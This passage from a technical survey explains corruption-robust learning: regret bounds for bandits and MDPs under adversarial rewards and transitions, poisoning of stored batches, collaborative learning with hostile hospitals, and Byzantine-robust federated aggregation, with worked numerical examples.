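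Least squares counts each observation in proportion to a². The 100 false observations count for 1 each and each honest one counts for 0.0001, so the estimated weight stays negative for another million rounds. In each of these rounds the learner picks −0.01 instead of 0.01 and loses 0.02, for a total loss of about 20,000.

A wider interval does not change this, because the interval extends equally far on both sides of the estimate. While the estimate is negative, the most optimistic choice is still −0.01. With the worst value of a, this kind of learner has regret of order √(CT), however wide its intervals. Tabular learners avoid the problem because every visit to a state and action counts equally towards its average.

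### Giving less weight to uncertain data

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, solved this for MDPs by extending the weighting that He and colleagues had used for linear bandits. The learner gives each observation the weight

min(1, α/u),

where u measures how unfamiliar the observation is and α is about 1/C. With a single feature, u = |a|/√Λ, where Λ starts at 1 and grows by the weight times a² with each observation.

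In the example, C is 100 and α is 0.01. The first false observation has u = 1, so its weight is 0.01. Later ones get slightly more weight as Λ grows, but the total for all 100 is about 1.25. By then an honest observation with a = 0.01 has u of about 0.007, which is below α, so it gets full weight. The estimate becomes positive after about 12,500 honest rounds. The learner loses about 200 in the corrupted rounds and 250 afterwards, compared with about 20,000 without the weights. Even with the worst value of a, it loses only about 2,400.

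The general proof follows the same idea:

1. Measured against the width of the confidence interval, a false reward that is off by c can shift the estimate by up to about u × c.
2. The weight reduces this to at most α × c, so all the corruption together has an effect of at most αC.
3. With α of about 1/C, that is a constant. The interval needs to be only a constant factor wider than it would be without corruption.
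4. The learner takes longer to learn about unfamiliar actions, which adds a loss proportional to C.

In an MDP, the learner runs one such regression for each step of the episode, working back from the last. Each regression fits the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. False rewards and false transitions both change this sum, so the same weights limit the influence of both. A small set of corrupted episodes cannot determine the policy, because the learner gives data about unfamiliar situations little weight until there is enough of it.

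For a linear MDP with d features, the regret is of order

H√(d³T) + HdC,

up to logarithmic factors, even if the attacker sees each action first. The budget C applies separately to each step of the episode, which accounts for the factor H in the second term. With ten features, ten steps and a million episodes, the first term is about 316,000 and the second is 100 × C. At C = 1,000 the corruption adds 100,000. At C = 10,000 it adds a million, so the bound guarantees nothing.

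The second term can be improved by at most a constant and logarithmic factors. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) constructs linear MDPs on which every learner has expected regret of at least (H − 2)(d − 1)C/64, when T is at least of order dCH + H². The attacker changes only transitions and can send the agent only to states it could already have reached. For the same ten features and ten steps, this lower bound is about 1.1 × C, so the regret due to corruption could still be far below 100 × C.

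As in linear bandits, the weighted learner has to know C or guess an upper bound on it. If the attacker must act before seeing the learner's action, the learner can avoid this requirement by using Wei and colleagues' method.

### Bounds with the square root of C

Two results from 2026 give regret bounds that depend less on C, but only for false losses (a loss is the negative of a reward). Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs*, assume that the learner knows the transitions. The learner's regret is then of order U + √(UC), where U grows like log T and is larger when good and bad actions are hard to tell apart. A second bound depends on the variance of the losses, so the regret is small when losses are nearly constant and C is small. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*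 (2026) proves a bound of the same form when transitions are fixed but unknown, for a learner that sees the losses of all actions.

Li and colleagues count the altered losses as real, as in the √C bounds for bandits. The smaller dependence on C therefore helps when the environment itself changes, but not much against poisoning.

### When transitions can change in every episode

A regret bound of √T + C gives no useful guarantee if the attacker changes the transitions in every episode. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proved that sublinear regret is still possible when the attacker fixes all the changes in advance. Here regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy under the transitions that actually occurred.

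That policy may have to remember what happened earlier in the episode. In their example, five episodes alternate between two sets of transitions, A, B, A, B, A. The last decision always takes place in the same state, but the right action depends on which set is in use, and an earlier state reveals which one. A policy that looks only at the current state gets two of the five episodes wrong, while one that remembers the earlier state gets all five right.

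The best possible regret over T episodes is of order √((SA)^H × T), where each episode has H steps, with S states and A actions at each step. With two states, two actions and ten steps, (SA)^H is about a million, so the bound is no better than T until the learner has run for about a million episodes. With 20 steps, that number rises to about a trillion.

This is very pessimistic if only part of the environment is vulnerable, such as one router in a network. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) lets the attacker control the transitions at Λ fixed steps of each episode. If these steps are consecutive, the regret is of order H√(T(SA)^(Λ+1)), which is exponential in Λ but not in H. With two states, two actions and ten steps per episode, one of them vulnerable, that is about 40,000 over a million episodes, where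 the loss at each step is at most 1. A bound in terms of C would be linear in T here, because the attacker corrupts every episode.

The method separates what the attacker controls from what stays the same. For each possible outcome at the vulnerable steps, the learner estimates how the rest of the episode will go, and those estimates remain valid in every episode. The method assumes the learner knows which steps are vulnerable. Without that knowledge, the regret grows like T^(2/3).

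### A constant fraction of corrupted episodes

When an attacker corrupts a fixed fraction ε of the episodes, a more natural goal is a near-optimal policy. In 2021 Xuezhou Zhang, Yiding Chen, Xiaojin Zhu and Wen Sun proved that no learner can guarantee a policy closer to the optimum than order ε. They also showed that natural policy gradient, a standard method that improves the policy directly in small steps, gets within order √ε if rewards are bounded. If false rewards can be arbitrarily large, a version that filters out suspicious data gets within order ε^(1/4). At ε = 1%, the values of ε, √ε and ε^(1/4) are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32.

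Their analysis requires a starting distribution that covers the relevant states well, so it avoids much of the difficulty of exploration. The weighted learner does not need such a distribution. With C = εT, its bound on average loss is of order Hdε in a linear MDP, and this dependence on ε is the best possible. But with 1% corruption, ten features and ten steps, Hdε is 1, so the better rate is useful only when corruption is rarer.

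*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies a tabular learner under malicious noise, where chance decides which rewards are corrupted and the attacker chooses the false values based on everything that has happened so far. The data come from a fixed policy that tries every action in every state, so the attacker can't hide a good action by discouraging the agent from trying it, which was the main attack on the bandit and chain learners.

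The learner can also treat the choice of defence as a game. Andi Nika, Adish Singla and Goran Radanovic (2023) let a defender choose the settings of a defence in each of T rounds against an attacker who adapts. Using a bandit algorithm, they obtained regret of order √T compared with the best fixed setting in hindsight. This guarantees that the defender learns which setting works best, though even that setting may work poorly.

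### Learning from a stored batch

Many agents learn from stored records, such as past treatments, without acting themselves, so an attacker can edit the whole batch of records before training. Yuzhe Ma, Xuezhou Zhang, Wen Sun and Xiaojin Zhu showed in 2019 how to find the smallest reward changes that make the learner adopt the attacker's target policy. For a learner that estimates a tabular MDP from the batch and then computes the best policy, finding these changes is a convex optimisation problem.

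In the machine example from the introduction, an attacker may need to change only a few records. Running a worn machine earns 1, and the learner stops repairing worn machines once this reward appears to exceed 2. Suppose only 50 of 10,000 records show a worn machine running. If the attacker changes the reward in 13 of them from 1 to 5, the average rises to 2.04. Changing 0.13% of the batch is therefore enough to make the learner run worn machines forever.

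*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that no learner can fully avoid this weakness. If the attacker controls a fraction ε of the batch and rewards are at most 1 per step, some tabular problem forces a loss of order HSAε per episode, where S and A are now the total numbers of states and actions. In rough outline, suppose one state-action pair gives a reward of 1 with probability SAε/2 and all others give none. If every pair has an equal share of the records, those showing a reward make up ε/2 of the batch. The attacker can erase these rewards and add equally many to another pair, changing a fraction ε of the batch in total. The learner then can't tell which pair really gives rewards, and an agent that chooses the wrong one misses out on them at every step it could have spent at the right one.

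Errors on rare data can matter more in reinforcement learning than in classification. If a classifier is wrong about a rare input, its average error stays small because the input is also rare after training. But an agent's policy determines which states it visits, so a state-action pair that makes up 1% of the batch can account for almost every step the agent takes afterwards. An attacker can therefore do a lot of damage by corrupting a small, rarely visited part of the data.

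Defences depend on how well the batch covers the problem. Ye and colleagues, who also studied stored batches in 2024, measure this coverage with a number κ, which is of order 1/d for a well-covered linear problem. Corruption adds at most order HC/(κT) to the loss of their learner's policy, and they prove that no learner can avoid a loss of order C/(κT).

Certificates for individual decisions also exist for learners trained on stored batches. COPA, a method that Fan Wu and colleagues published in 2022, trains separate policies on separate parts of the batch and combines them, much like the majority vote for classifiers. In 2025, Shijie Liu, Andrew Cullen and colleagues used differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no small group of records can change the result much. Their certificates cover single actions and the expected total reward. In their experiments, the guaranteed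 performance fell by no more than half with up to 7% of the data poisoned, while the earlier method stayed within that limit only up to 0.008%.

### Where the bounds match

The table compares the loss that known learners can guarantee with the loss that no learner can avoid, for the main settings. It omits constants and logarithmic factors. The first two rows give only the regret that corruption adds, and the first row also omits factors that depend on the size of the problem.

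| Setting | Guaranteed | Unavoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular, C unknown, attacker acts before seeing the action | C | C |
| Linear MDP, C known, attacker acts after seeing it | HdC | HdC |
| Stored batch with coverage κ (loss from corruption) | HC/(κT) | C/(κT) |
| Transitions change in every episode (total regret) | √((SA)^H × T) | √((SA)^H × T) |

Only the stored-batch row has a gap. Ye and colleagues suspect that this gap, a factor of H, comes from κ, which tends to shrink as episodes get longer.

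Other gaps remain outside the corruption terms. For linear MDPs, the proof for the weighted learner adds a factor of √d to the part of the regret that does not depend on C. For linear bandits, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* removed the last extra factor of √d, achieving regret of d√T + dC even when the true rewards also change from round to round. For tabular MDPs, it is open whether a learner that doesn't know C can replace 1/Δ with a finer measure of difficulty while corruption still adds only C to the regret.

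If the attacker reacts to each action and the learner doesn't know C, a regret bound of √T + C is impossible. A bandit is an MDP with one state, so the trade-off between clean regret and robustness in bandits also applies to MDPs.

A classifier can keep its average error within a constant factor of the corrupted fraction of its data, however complex its hypothesis class. This guarantee has no counterpart in reinforcement learning, where lower bounds for linear MDPs and stored batches of data show that the loss must also grow with the number of features or the size of the table.

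A classifier can also learn perfectly from a stream in which an attacker controls a random share of the examples, as long as every label is correct and some classifier in the class is perfect. Requiring the attacker to report only possible outcomes does not protect an agent in the same way. If an action sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, the attacker can lower its observed success rate by reporting extra failures, each of which is a possible outcome.

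The certificates that rely on separate parts of the data do not extend to an agent that learns by acting, because they assume that each corrupted record affects only one part. In online learning, one false reward can change what the agent does next, and therefore the data that every part receives from then on.

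## Data pooled from many sources, some of them hostile

Suppose 100 hospitals want to predict a disease from patient records. The same rule determines who has the disease everywhere, but each hospital treats a different mix of patients. If every hospital trains its own classifier, together they need 100 times as many records as one hospital. Pooling can greatly reduce this number, but it also lets one hostile hospital affect what the others learn.

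### When all the hospitals are honest

In *Collaborative PAC Learning*, Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017) require an error of at most ε on each hospital's own patients, so a low average over all hospitals is not enough. They measure the sample overhead, the total number of records divided by the number that one hospital would need on its own. Training separately for n hospitals has an overhead of n. Their method reduces it to order ln n, provided that n is at most of the order of the VC dimension d.

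The method trains one classifier on equal shares of records from all the hospitals, with enough records to bring its average error across hospitals to ε/4. At most half of the hospitals can then have an error above ε/2. The learner tests the classifier on a few fresh records from each hospital. Hospitals where the classifier does well keep it, and the others go on to another round.

For 100 hospitals this takes at most seven rounds. Each round needs about four times as many records as one hospital would need alone, because its error target is a quarter as large. The overhead is therefore about 28, not counting the tests.

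Blum and colleagues also proved that the factor of ln n is unavoidable in the worst case. Suppose each hospital may or may not have a group of patients, found nowhere else, that makes up a fraction 2ε of its patients. If a hospital's sample includes no one from such a group, the hospital may have no such patients, or the sample may have missed them by chance. With more hospitals, a miss at one or more of them becomes more likely, so the learner needs more records from each one.

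If the hospitals prefer to share one classifier, the learner can train a series of classifiers and combine them by majority vote. It keeps drawing records even from hospitals where earlier classifiers already do well, until at least 60% of the classifiers do well at each hospital. The vote can be wrong about a patient only if at least a sixth of the classifiers that do well at that patient's hospital are wrong, so its error there is at most six times their average error. The original overhead was of order ln² n, and later work improved the logarithmic factors.

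### When some hospitals lie

Even one hostile hospital can make it impossible to learn an accurate shared classifier. Suppose hospital A reports that all patients with a certain marker have the disease, hospital B reports that none do, and no other hospital treats such patients. One of the two is lying, but the learner can't tell which, however much data the hospitals send.

Qiao (2018), in *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, avoids this problem by giving each hospital its own classifier. A and B each get one that fits their own records, and it doesn't matter what the liar gets. If up to a fraction η of n hospitals are hostile, the overhead is of order

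ηn + ln n,

again when n is at most of order d. For n = 100 and η = 10%, that is 10 + 4.6, or about 15, compared with 100 for training separately. The hostile hospitals may work together and may know every record that the honest ones have sent.

The learner works in rounds:

1. It asks every remaining hospital for a set of records.
2. It searches for a group of at least 90% of these hospitals whose records some classifier fits perfectly.
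3. It tests that classifier on fresh records from each hospital, and hospitals where it does well keep it and leave.
4. Once the hostile hospitals could make up more than a tenth of those remaining, it trains a separate classifier for each.

As long as at most a tenth of the hospitals are hostile, the honest ones form a suitable group. The search may find a different group that includes hostile hospitals, but at least 80% of the remaining hospitals are still both honest and in the group. The classifier fits all the records from these honest hospitals, so its average error on their patients is low. The hostile hospitals can influence which classifier the learner picks, but only among those that fit these honest records.

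No learner can avoid the ηn term. Suppose only one honest hospital has informative records, and all the other honest ones treat a single type of patient whose diagnosis is obvious. Each hostile hospital imitates the informative one but labels its patients by a different, randomly chosen rule. The learner cannot tell the informative honest hospital from the ηn hostile ones, so it has to collect enough records to learn the rule each of them uses.

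The figure of 15 leaves out constants, which matter a lot for 100 hospitals. If 10 of them are hostile, the learner pools data only once. That round aims for an average error of ε/10 and collects four times as many records as this would normally take, so it uses about 40 times as many records as training for one hospital. The resulting model is accurate enough for at least 64 hospitals, and the other 36 or fewer then train separately. This brings the overhead to about 76, not counting the tests. Pooling helps more when hostile hospitals are rarer. With 10 among 1,000, the same rough calculation gives an overhead of less than 200, compared with 1,000 if every hospital trained separately.

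### The cost of searching

The search in step 2 is the main practical obstacle. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 90 hospitals out of 100, and in the worst case the learner has to try to fit a classifier to each choice, whereas training separately requires only 100 fits.

A faster search is unlikely to work in every case, because Qiao shows that it would also solve a well-known hard problem, finding a large clique in a graph. A clique is a set of points that are all connected to each other. Here each point is a hospital, and a line connects two hospitals if their records do not conflict. In the hard cases, one classifier fits a whole group of hospitals exactly when the group is a clique. Even when a graph of n points contains a clique that includes a constant fraction of them, finding one of size n^(1−β) is NP-hard for any β below 1.

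This rules out fast versions of one method, and Qiao conjectured that no other method is fast either. If the conjecture is true and the number of hostile hospitals grows like some power of n, any learner that makes only polynomially many fits has nearly the same overhead as training separately.

### Why it helps to know where each record came from

Corrupting a fixed share of individual records sets a minimum on the learner's error, but corrupting the same share of whole hospitals does not. Suppose the learner wants to know whether 50% or 51% of patients have a disease. An attacker who can change 1% of individual records can make one case look exactly like the other, however many records there are.

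Now suppose each hospital sends 10,000 records and the attacker has to take over whole hospitals. By chance alone, a hospital's rate typically varies by about half a percentage point, so rates of 50% and 51% are two standard deviations apart. To make one case look like the other, the attacker has to replace the data from about 68% of the hospitals. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (Kamath, Majid and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in general, a small difference of γ between two distributions becomes a difference of order γ√m between sets of m records, until it approaches 1.

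Konstantinov and colleagues use this to learn a shared classifier whose error tends to the best possible as each hospital's dataset grows, provided fewer than half of the hospitals are hostile.

Their learner compares every two hospitals. The distance between two datasets is the largest difference between the error rates that any one classifier in the class has on them. The learner trusts a hospital if its data are within a set distance of the data from at least half of the others, and it trains on all the trusted data together. The proof has three steps:

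1. All honest hospitals draw their patients from the same distribution, so with enough records their datasets are close to each other. Since they are the majority, the learner trusts all of them.
2. A hostile hospital that passes the test is close to at least half of the others, which must include an honest one.
3. Its data can therefore change the measured error of any classifier only slightly, and this effect shrinks as the datasets grow.

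With n hospitals, m records from each and a hostile fraction η, the excess error is typically of order

1/√((1 − η)nm) + η/√m.

For ten hospitals with 10,000 records each and one of them hostile, this is 0.33% + 0.1% = 0.43%, compared with 1% for a hospital that learns alone. With the theorem's constants and 95% confidence, the values are 6.3% for pooling and 8.9% for learning alone, before adding terms for the complexity of the class. An honest hospital can therefore gain from pooling even if another is hostile. The learner doesn't need to know η, and if nobody is hostile it learns at the usual rate.

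These figures assume the attacker controls a fixed set of hospitals. If the attacker can choose which hospitals to corrupt after seeing all the data, the proven bound has η^(1/4) in place of η. Konstantinov and colleagues suspect the larger bound comes only from a weakness in their proof.

The learner has to use where each record came from. If it merges all the data, an attacker who controls a tenth of the hospitals can force an error of more than 1.4% with probability above 1/20, however large the datasets are.

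Adding more hospitals does not remove the attacker's influence either. Suppose 10 of 100 hospitals are hostile, each hospital sends 1,000 records, and one patient in 9,000 has a certain rare condition. The 90 honest hospitals send about ten records of such patients in total. Each hostile hospital sends one such record with the wrong label, so the learner sees about ten records with each label. Having one such patient is not unusual for a hospital, so comparing hospitals does not expose the hostile ones. The same happens with 1,000 hospitals if 100 are hostile. In general, the attacker can force an error of order η/m, which falls only as each hospital sends more records.

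| | Blum and colleagues | Qiao | Konstantinov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile hospitals | None | A fraction η | Fewer than half |
| Honest hospitals' patients | May differ | May differ | Same distribution |
| Perfect classifier in the class | Assumed | Assumed | Not needed |
| Output | Shared or separate classifiers | Separate classifiers | One shared classifier |

### An attack on any learning protocol

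In the multi-party attack of Mahloujifar and colleagues, the attacker controls k of n hospitals and can shift their data by at most p, for instance by replacing each record with probability p. The attack can reduce the probability of successful learning by order pk/n, regardless of how many records each hospital sends. It works against any protocol with a deterministic final step and runs in polynomial time. If the honest data are correctly labeled, the poisoned data can be too.

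The attack biases the training process towards failure, much like the attacks on data streams. If training fails with probability μ without an attack, the proof shows that an attacker can raise this to about

μ^(1 − pk/n).

An attacker with full control of one hospital in ten raises a failure probability of 50% to 54% and one of 10% to 13%, but raises a probability of one in a million only to four in a million. The paper's main theorem is worded more strongly, with the probability of success falling by a factor of 1 − pk/n whatever its initial value. This wording cannot be right for a learner that succeeds on every dataset the honest hospitals could produce, because the attacker sends only records that honest hospitals could have sent. The probability of success falls by an amount of order pk/n only if the learner already fails with some constant probability.

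This is why the attack is compatible with Konstantinov and colleagues' result. If success means an excess error below 1%, their learner becomes less likely to fail as each hospital sends more records, and the attack does little harm by multiplying that tiny probability by four. If the target is instead so strict that the learner misses it half the time, the attack raises the failure rate by a few percentage points, but the target gets closer to the best possible error as the datasets grow. An attacker can therefore always make the result somewhat worse than usual, but the usual excess error keeps shrinking with more data.

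The attack theorem also allows honest hospitals to have different data distributions. An attacker who controls the only hospital that treats a certain condition can leave that condition out of the pooled data by sending correctly labelled records of other patients. Comparing hospitals does not reveal the omission, because none of the others has patients with that condition.

### When honest hospitals differ

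Kamath and colleagues proved one of the strongest recent results on hostile sources. Their learner estimates how common each of K categories is, for example the share of patients with each diagnosis, so it does not produce a classifier. If a small enough fraction η of the hospitals is hostile, the total error is of order

η√(log(1/η)/m).

The method runs in polynomial time. For η = 10% and m = 10,000, the formula gives 0.15 percentage points. A learner that ignores where records came from cannot guarantee an error below order η, which here is 10 percentage points.

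For any set of diagnoses, the share of a hospital's patients who have one of them varies among honest hospitals by a known amount due to chance. To move the overall average by Δ, a fraction η of the hospitals must each deviate by about Δ/η, which adds about η × (Δ/η)² = Δ²/η to the variance. The learner looks for a large group of hospitals in which the variance exceeds the expected level by at most order η log(1/η)/m, which limits Δ to the error in the formula. With K diagnoses there are 2^K sets to check, so the method replaces all these checks with a single condition on a matrix.

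With unlimited computing time, the best possible error is of order η/√m. Kamath and colleagues give evidence that efficient methods cannot remove the extra factor of √log(1/η), at least when those methods learn only from approximate averages over the data.

The theorem requires many sources, no matter how many records each one sends. With 50 diagnoses and η = 10%, it requires about 2,200 hospitals, ignoring constants. It therefore suits data from thousands of phones better than data from a group of hospitals.

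It allows honest sources to differ slightly. If each honest hospital's distribution is within ω of a common one, the error increases by order ω. When hospitals differ by two percentage points, this increase can be far larger than the 0.15 points due to the attacker, and longer records do not reduce it.

*On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) shows that differences between honest participants cause a similar lasting error in federated regression. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) remove this error by letting participants learn features together while each fits its own final layer. Like Qiao's separate classifiers, this method does not require all participants to use the same model.

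If honest sources are a minority, a learner may be unable to tell which model fits their data. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) therefore studies learners that return a short list of candidate models, at least one of which should be close to the true one.

Noisy labels can remove much of the benefit of pooling even if nobody is hostile. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) studies hospitals that share the same best rule but have some random label errors. The sample sizes below are for 100 hospitals, d = 100 and a target of ε = 1% above the best rule's error, ignoring constants and logarithms.

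| Labels | Pooling | Training separately |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 25% wrong at random | about 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The extra records are needed to test whether a classifier suits a hospital. With correct labels, the learner has to distinguish an error rate of 0% from 1%, which takes about 1/ε = 100 records, but with noisy labels it has to distinguish 25% from 26%, which takes about 1/ε² = 10,000. Pooling still helps for more complex classes of classifiers, where training separately takes more records than testing. Noise is a further problem for Qiao's learner because its search requires a classifier that fits every honest record perfectly.

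### Self-interested hospitals

A hospital can weaken the pool without being hostile, because collecting records costs money and every participant benefits from the shared classifier, whoever paid for the data. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) gives an example with two hospitals and two types of patient. At each hospital, 98% of patients are of its main type and 2% are of the other hospital's main type. Each hospital wants an error of at most 1%, so the training data must include both types.

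If each hospital sends one record, the learner receives both types with probability at least 96%. But if one hospital sends nothing, the other must send about 160 records to reach the same probability. Neither hospital can then send fewer records on its own and still reach it, so this wasteful arrangement is stable. In other cases, even the stable arrangement with the fewest total records requires more than full cooperation does, by a factor of order log(1/ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks.

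Procaccia and colleagues propose a central planner that tells each hospital how many records to send and reimburses its costs. Finding the cheapest plan is NP-hard, but when the class is finite, a linear program finds a plan whose cost is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. Because its costs are covered, a hospital gains nothing by misreporting what kinds of patients it treats. They prove that, for two participants and under certain conditions, any other payment rule that depends on the planned contributions and gives participants no reason to misreport can differ from this one only by fixed amounts. The scheme assumes that the hospitals actually collect the records assigned to them.

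Paying contributors for data gives them a reason to fabricate it. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) presents rewards that make honest reporting an exact or approximate Nash equilibrium, meaning that no contributor gains much by lying while the others are honest. The result does not rely on restrictive assumptions about the data's distribution. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) also requires that rewards fairly reflect what each source contributes.

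Whether participants have an incentive to report honestly can depend on how the rules are enforced. In *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026), participants first report how much data they are willing to collect. Honest reporting is an equilibrium under two of the paper's three enforcement models. Under the third, a participant can report less than it is willing to collect so that others collect more. It can then collect more than it reported and benefit from the others' extra data.

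None of these payment schemes stops an attacker who is willing to lose money. The equilibrium guarantees also assume that everyone else is honest, so if one hospital lies, honesty may no longer be the best choice for the others.

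## Participants who exchange gradients

Hospitals that may not share patient records can still train a model together through federated learning, for instance by sending only gradients to a server. One training step goes like this:

1. The server sends the current model to all n participants.
2. Each participant computes the gradient of the loss on its own data.
3. The participants send these gradients to the server.
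4. The server averages them and uses the average to update the model by gradient descent.

The server never sees the data, so it can't compare datasets to find a dishonest participant or tell whether a gradient comes from real records. Researchers call a participant who may send anything "Byzantine", a term from Leslie Lamport and colleagues' 1982 work on faulty computers. The usual model assumes that Byzantine participants work together and see every message. A participant who can only poison data is weaker, because they must still compute gradients correctly from the records they falsify.

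### Averages, medians and trimmed means

Suppose the model has a single weight and four honest participants send gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2.5. A fifth, Byzantine participant can make the overall average any number m by sending 5m − 10. The server can limit the harm by instead using the median, or a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

| Fifth gradient | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
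|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| −60 | −10 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 202 | 3 | 3 |

The median and the trimmed mean stay between 2 and 3 whatever the fifth participant sends, but this protection depends on how closely the honest participants agree. If the honest participants send −10, −5, 10 and 15, their average is still 2.5, but the attacker can put the median anywhere from −5 to 10.

### When half the participants are hostile

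Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that no rule helps once half the participants are hostile. Their proof uses two groups of participants and holds even if the server sees all the data.

Suppose the model is a single number and each of ten participants labels data according to the number they prefer. Five prefer −1 and five prefer +1. When the honest participants all agree, a robust learner should come close to the number they prefer, say within ½. The result must then be within ½ of −1 if the participants who prefer +1 are hostile, and within ½ of +1 if those who prefer −1 are hostile. The learner sees the same data in both cases, and no number meets both requirements. Allowing the learner to fail a third of the time in each case doesn't help, because both requirements would still have to hold at once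 with probability at least one third.

A similar argument limits how accurate a learner can be when the hostile participants are a minority. Suppose eight participants prefer 0 and two prefer 1. If those two are hostile, the right answer is 0. If two of the eight are hostile instead, the honest average is 2/8, so a learner that answers 0 is off by 0.25. When k of the n participants are hostile, a learner that is accurate whenever honest participants agree cannot guarantee an error below k/(n − k) times the largest disagreement among honest participants, however much data it has.

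Discarding the two outliers can also be unfair. Farhadkhani and colleagues give the example of moderating hate speech, where honest users disagree about which words are abusive and an outlier may be an honest user with a minority view.

### Turning false gradients into false data

Some researchers consider Byzantine participants unrealistic, since trusted organisations often own the machines that compute the gradients. False data are a more plausible threat, because anyone with a fake account can supply them. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that data poisoning and Byzantine gradient attacks are equally powerful in one setting.

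The setting is personalised learning, where each participant has a model of their own, θₙ, and the server keeps a shared model ρ. Training minimises the sum over all participants of

loss of θₙ on participant n's data + λ × (distance between ρ and θₙ)².

The second term keeps personal models close to the shared one, which helps participants with little data. Each participant sends the server 2λ(ρ − θₙ), the gradient of this term with respect to ρ.

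The theorem states that an attacker can bring the shared model to a target by sending false gradients if and only if some false dataset brings it as close to the target as they like. It assumes that

- the losses are convex and the step size is constant,
- the attacker's gradients settle down to a limit,
- anyone who supplies enough honest data gets the personal model they prefer, whatever the others supply.

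Farhadkhani and colleagues call the last condition local PAC* learning and prove that linear and logistic regression satisfy it. Deep networks generally don't, though the theory can apply to a network's last layer if the other layers stay fixed.

An attacker can turn a gradient attack into a data attack. Suppose the false gradients converge to g. Once the shared model reaches the attacker's target, a personal model equal to the target minus g/(2λ) would produce exactly this gradient. The attacker therefore labels many inputs with that personal model and trains on them as instructed. Local PAC* learning, which is meant to reward honest participants, then ensures that the trained model almost exactly matches the one used to label the inputs.

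For example, suppose ten honest participants have plenty of data and personal models of 0. The shared model is the average of all the personal models, so a single attacker who wants to move it to 1 needs a personal model of 11. If the penalty is the distance itself rather than its square, the shared model is the median, which stays at 0.

In an experiment with handwritten digits, ten honest users had 6,000 images each, and the attacker wanted the shared model to label every digit as the next one up. With the squared penalty, the attacker needed only 2,000 false examples, equal to 3.3% of the honest total. These were artificial images with pixel values outside the normal range, and an attack limited to valid pixel values needed far more examples. With the plain distance as the penalty, even the attack with false gradients failed.

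### Why Byzantine participants can do more harm

In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026, first posted in 2025) find a gap between the two attacks in uniform stability, which measures how much the loss on any input can change when one honest training example changes. A stable learner performs about as well on new data as on its training data.

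The server in their analysis uses a robust rule called SMEA, which averages the n − k gradients that agree best with one another. For convex losses, k hostile participants add instability of order

- k/(n − k) if they can only poison their data,
- √(k/(n − 2k)) or more if they are Byzantine and make up at least a third of the participants.

Both rates share a factor that depends on the step size, the number of steps and the largest possible gradient. Without that factor and the constants, the formulas give the following values.

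| Participants | Hostile | Poisoned data | Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 15 | 7 | 0.88 | 2.6 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.98 | 7.1 |

The proof for Byzantine participants uses an attack that can be shown with 15 participants, five of them Byzantine. In this example, no honest gradient can exceed 1 in size. Five honest participants send 1 and the other five send −1, so the honest average is 0. The Byzantine participants all send 2. The server averages the ten gradients with the smallest variance. The 2s and the 1s together have a variance of 0.25, compared with 1 for the ten honest gradients, so the server picks them and gets an average of 1.5.

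If one honest training example changes, the Byzantine participants notice the slightly different gradient and start sending gradients of one million. The server discards those gradients, so the average drops to about 0, which changes every update by about 1.5.

Participants who can only poison data can't do this. Their gradients come from real loss calculations, so they never exceed 1, and they fix their data before training, so they can't react to what others send. They can still arrange their data so that the server's choice of which gradients to average is nearly a tie. Changing one example can then make the server swap k of the n − k gradients it averages, which explains the rate k/(n − k).

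If fewer than a third of the participants are Byzantine, it is not known whether the gap between Byzantine attacks and data poisoning is still a difference in rates or only a constant factor. In simulations with 15 participants, Byzantine attacks did more harm than the worst data poisoning for every number of attackers from one to seven. The damage can still be small in absolute terms. Boudou and colleagues give an example that converts instability into error on new data by dividing it by 4(n − k), which is 40 when five of 15 participants are hostile.

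These bounds are consistent with the equivalence theorem because the two papers measure different things. Farhadkhani and colleagues ask which shared models an attacker can reach when the server adds up the gradients. Their attacker can choose a new false dataset, as large as necessary, for each set of honest data. Boudou and colleagues ask how much changing one honest example affects the result under conditions the theorem doesn't cover, where the server uses a robust rule, gradients have a maximum size and the false data stay fixed.

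The gap also gives a practical reason to verify gradients. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which would let participants prove, without revealing their data, that their gradients come from a dataset they committed to in advance. This would limit a Byzantine participant to poisoning data.

### Does robustness prevent learning?

*On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Raynal and Troncoso, 2024) argues that participants cannot filter out all harmful updates and still learn from each other. Most robust rules either measure how far an update is from some reference or test how it affects the model's errors.

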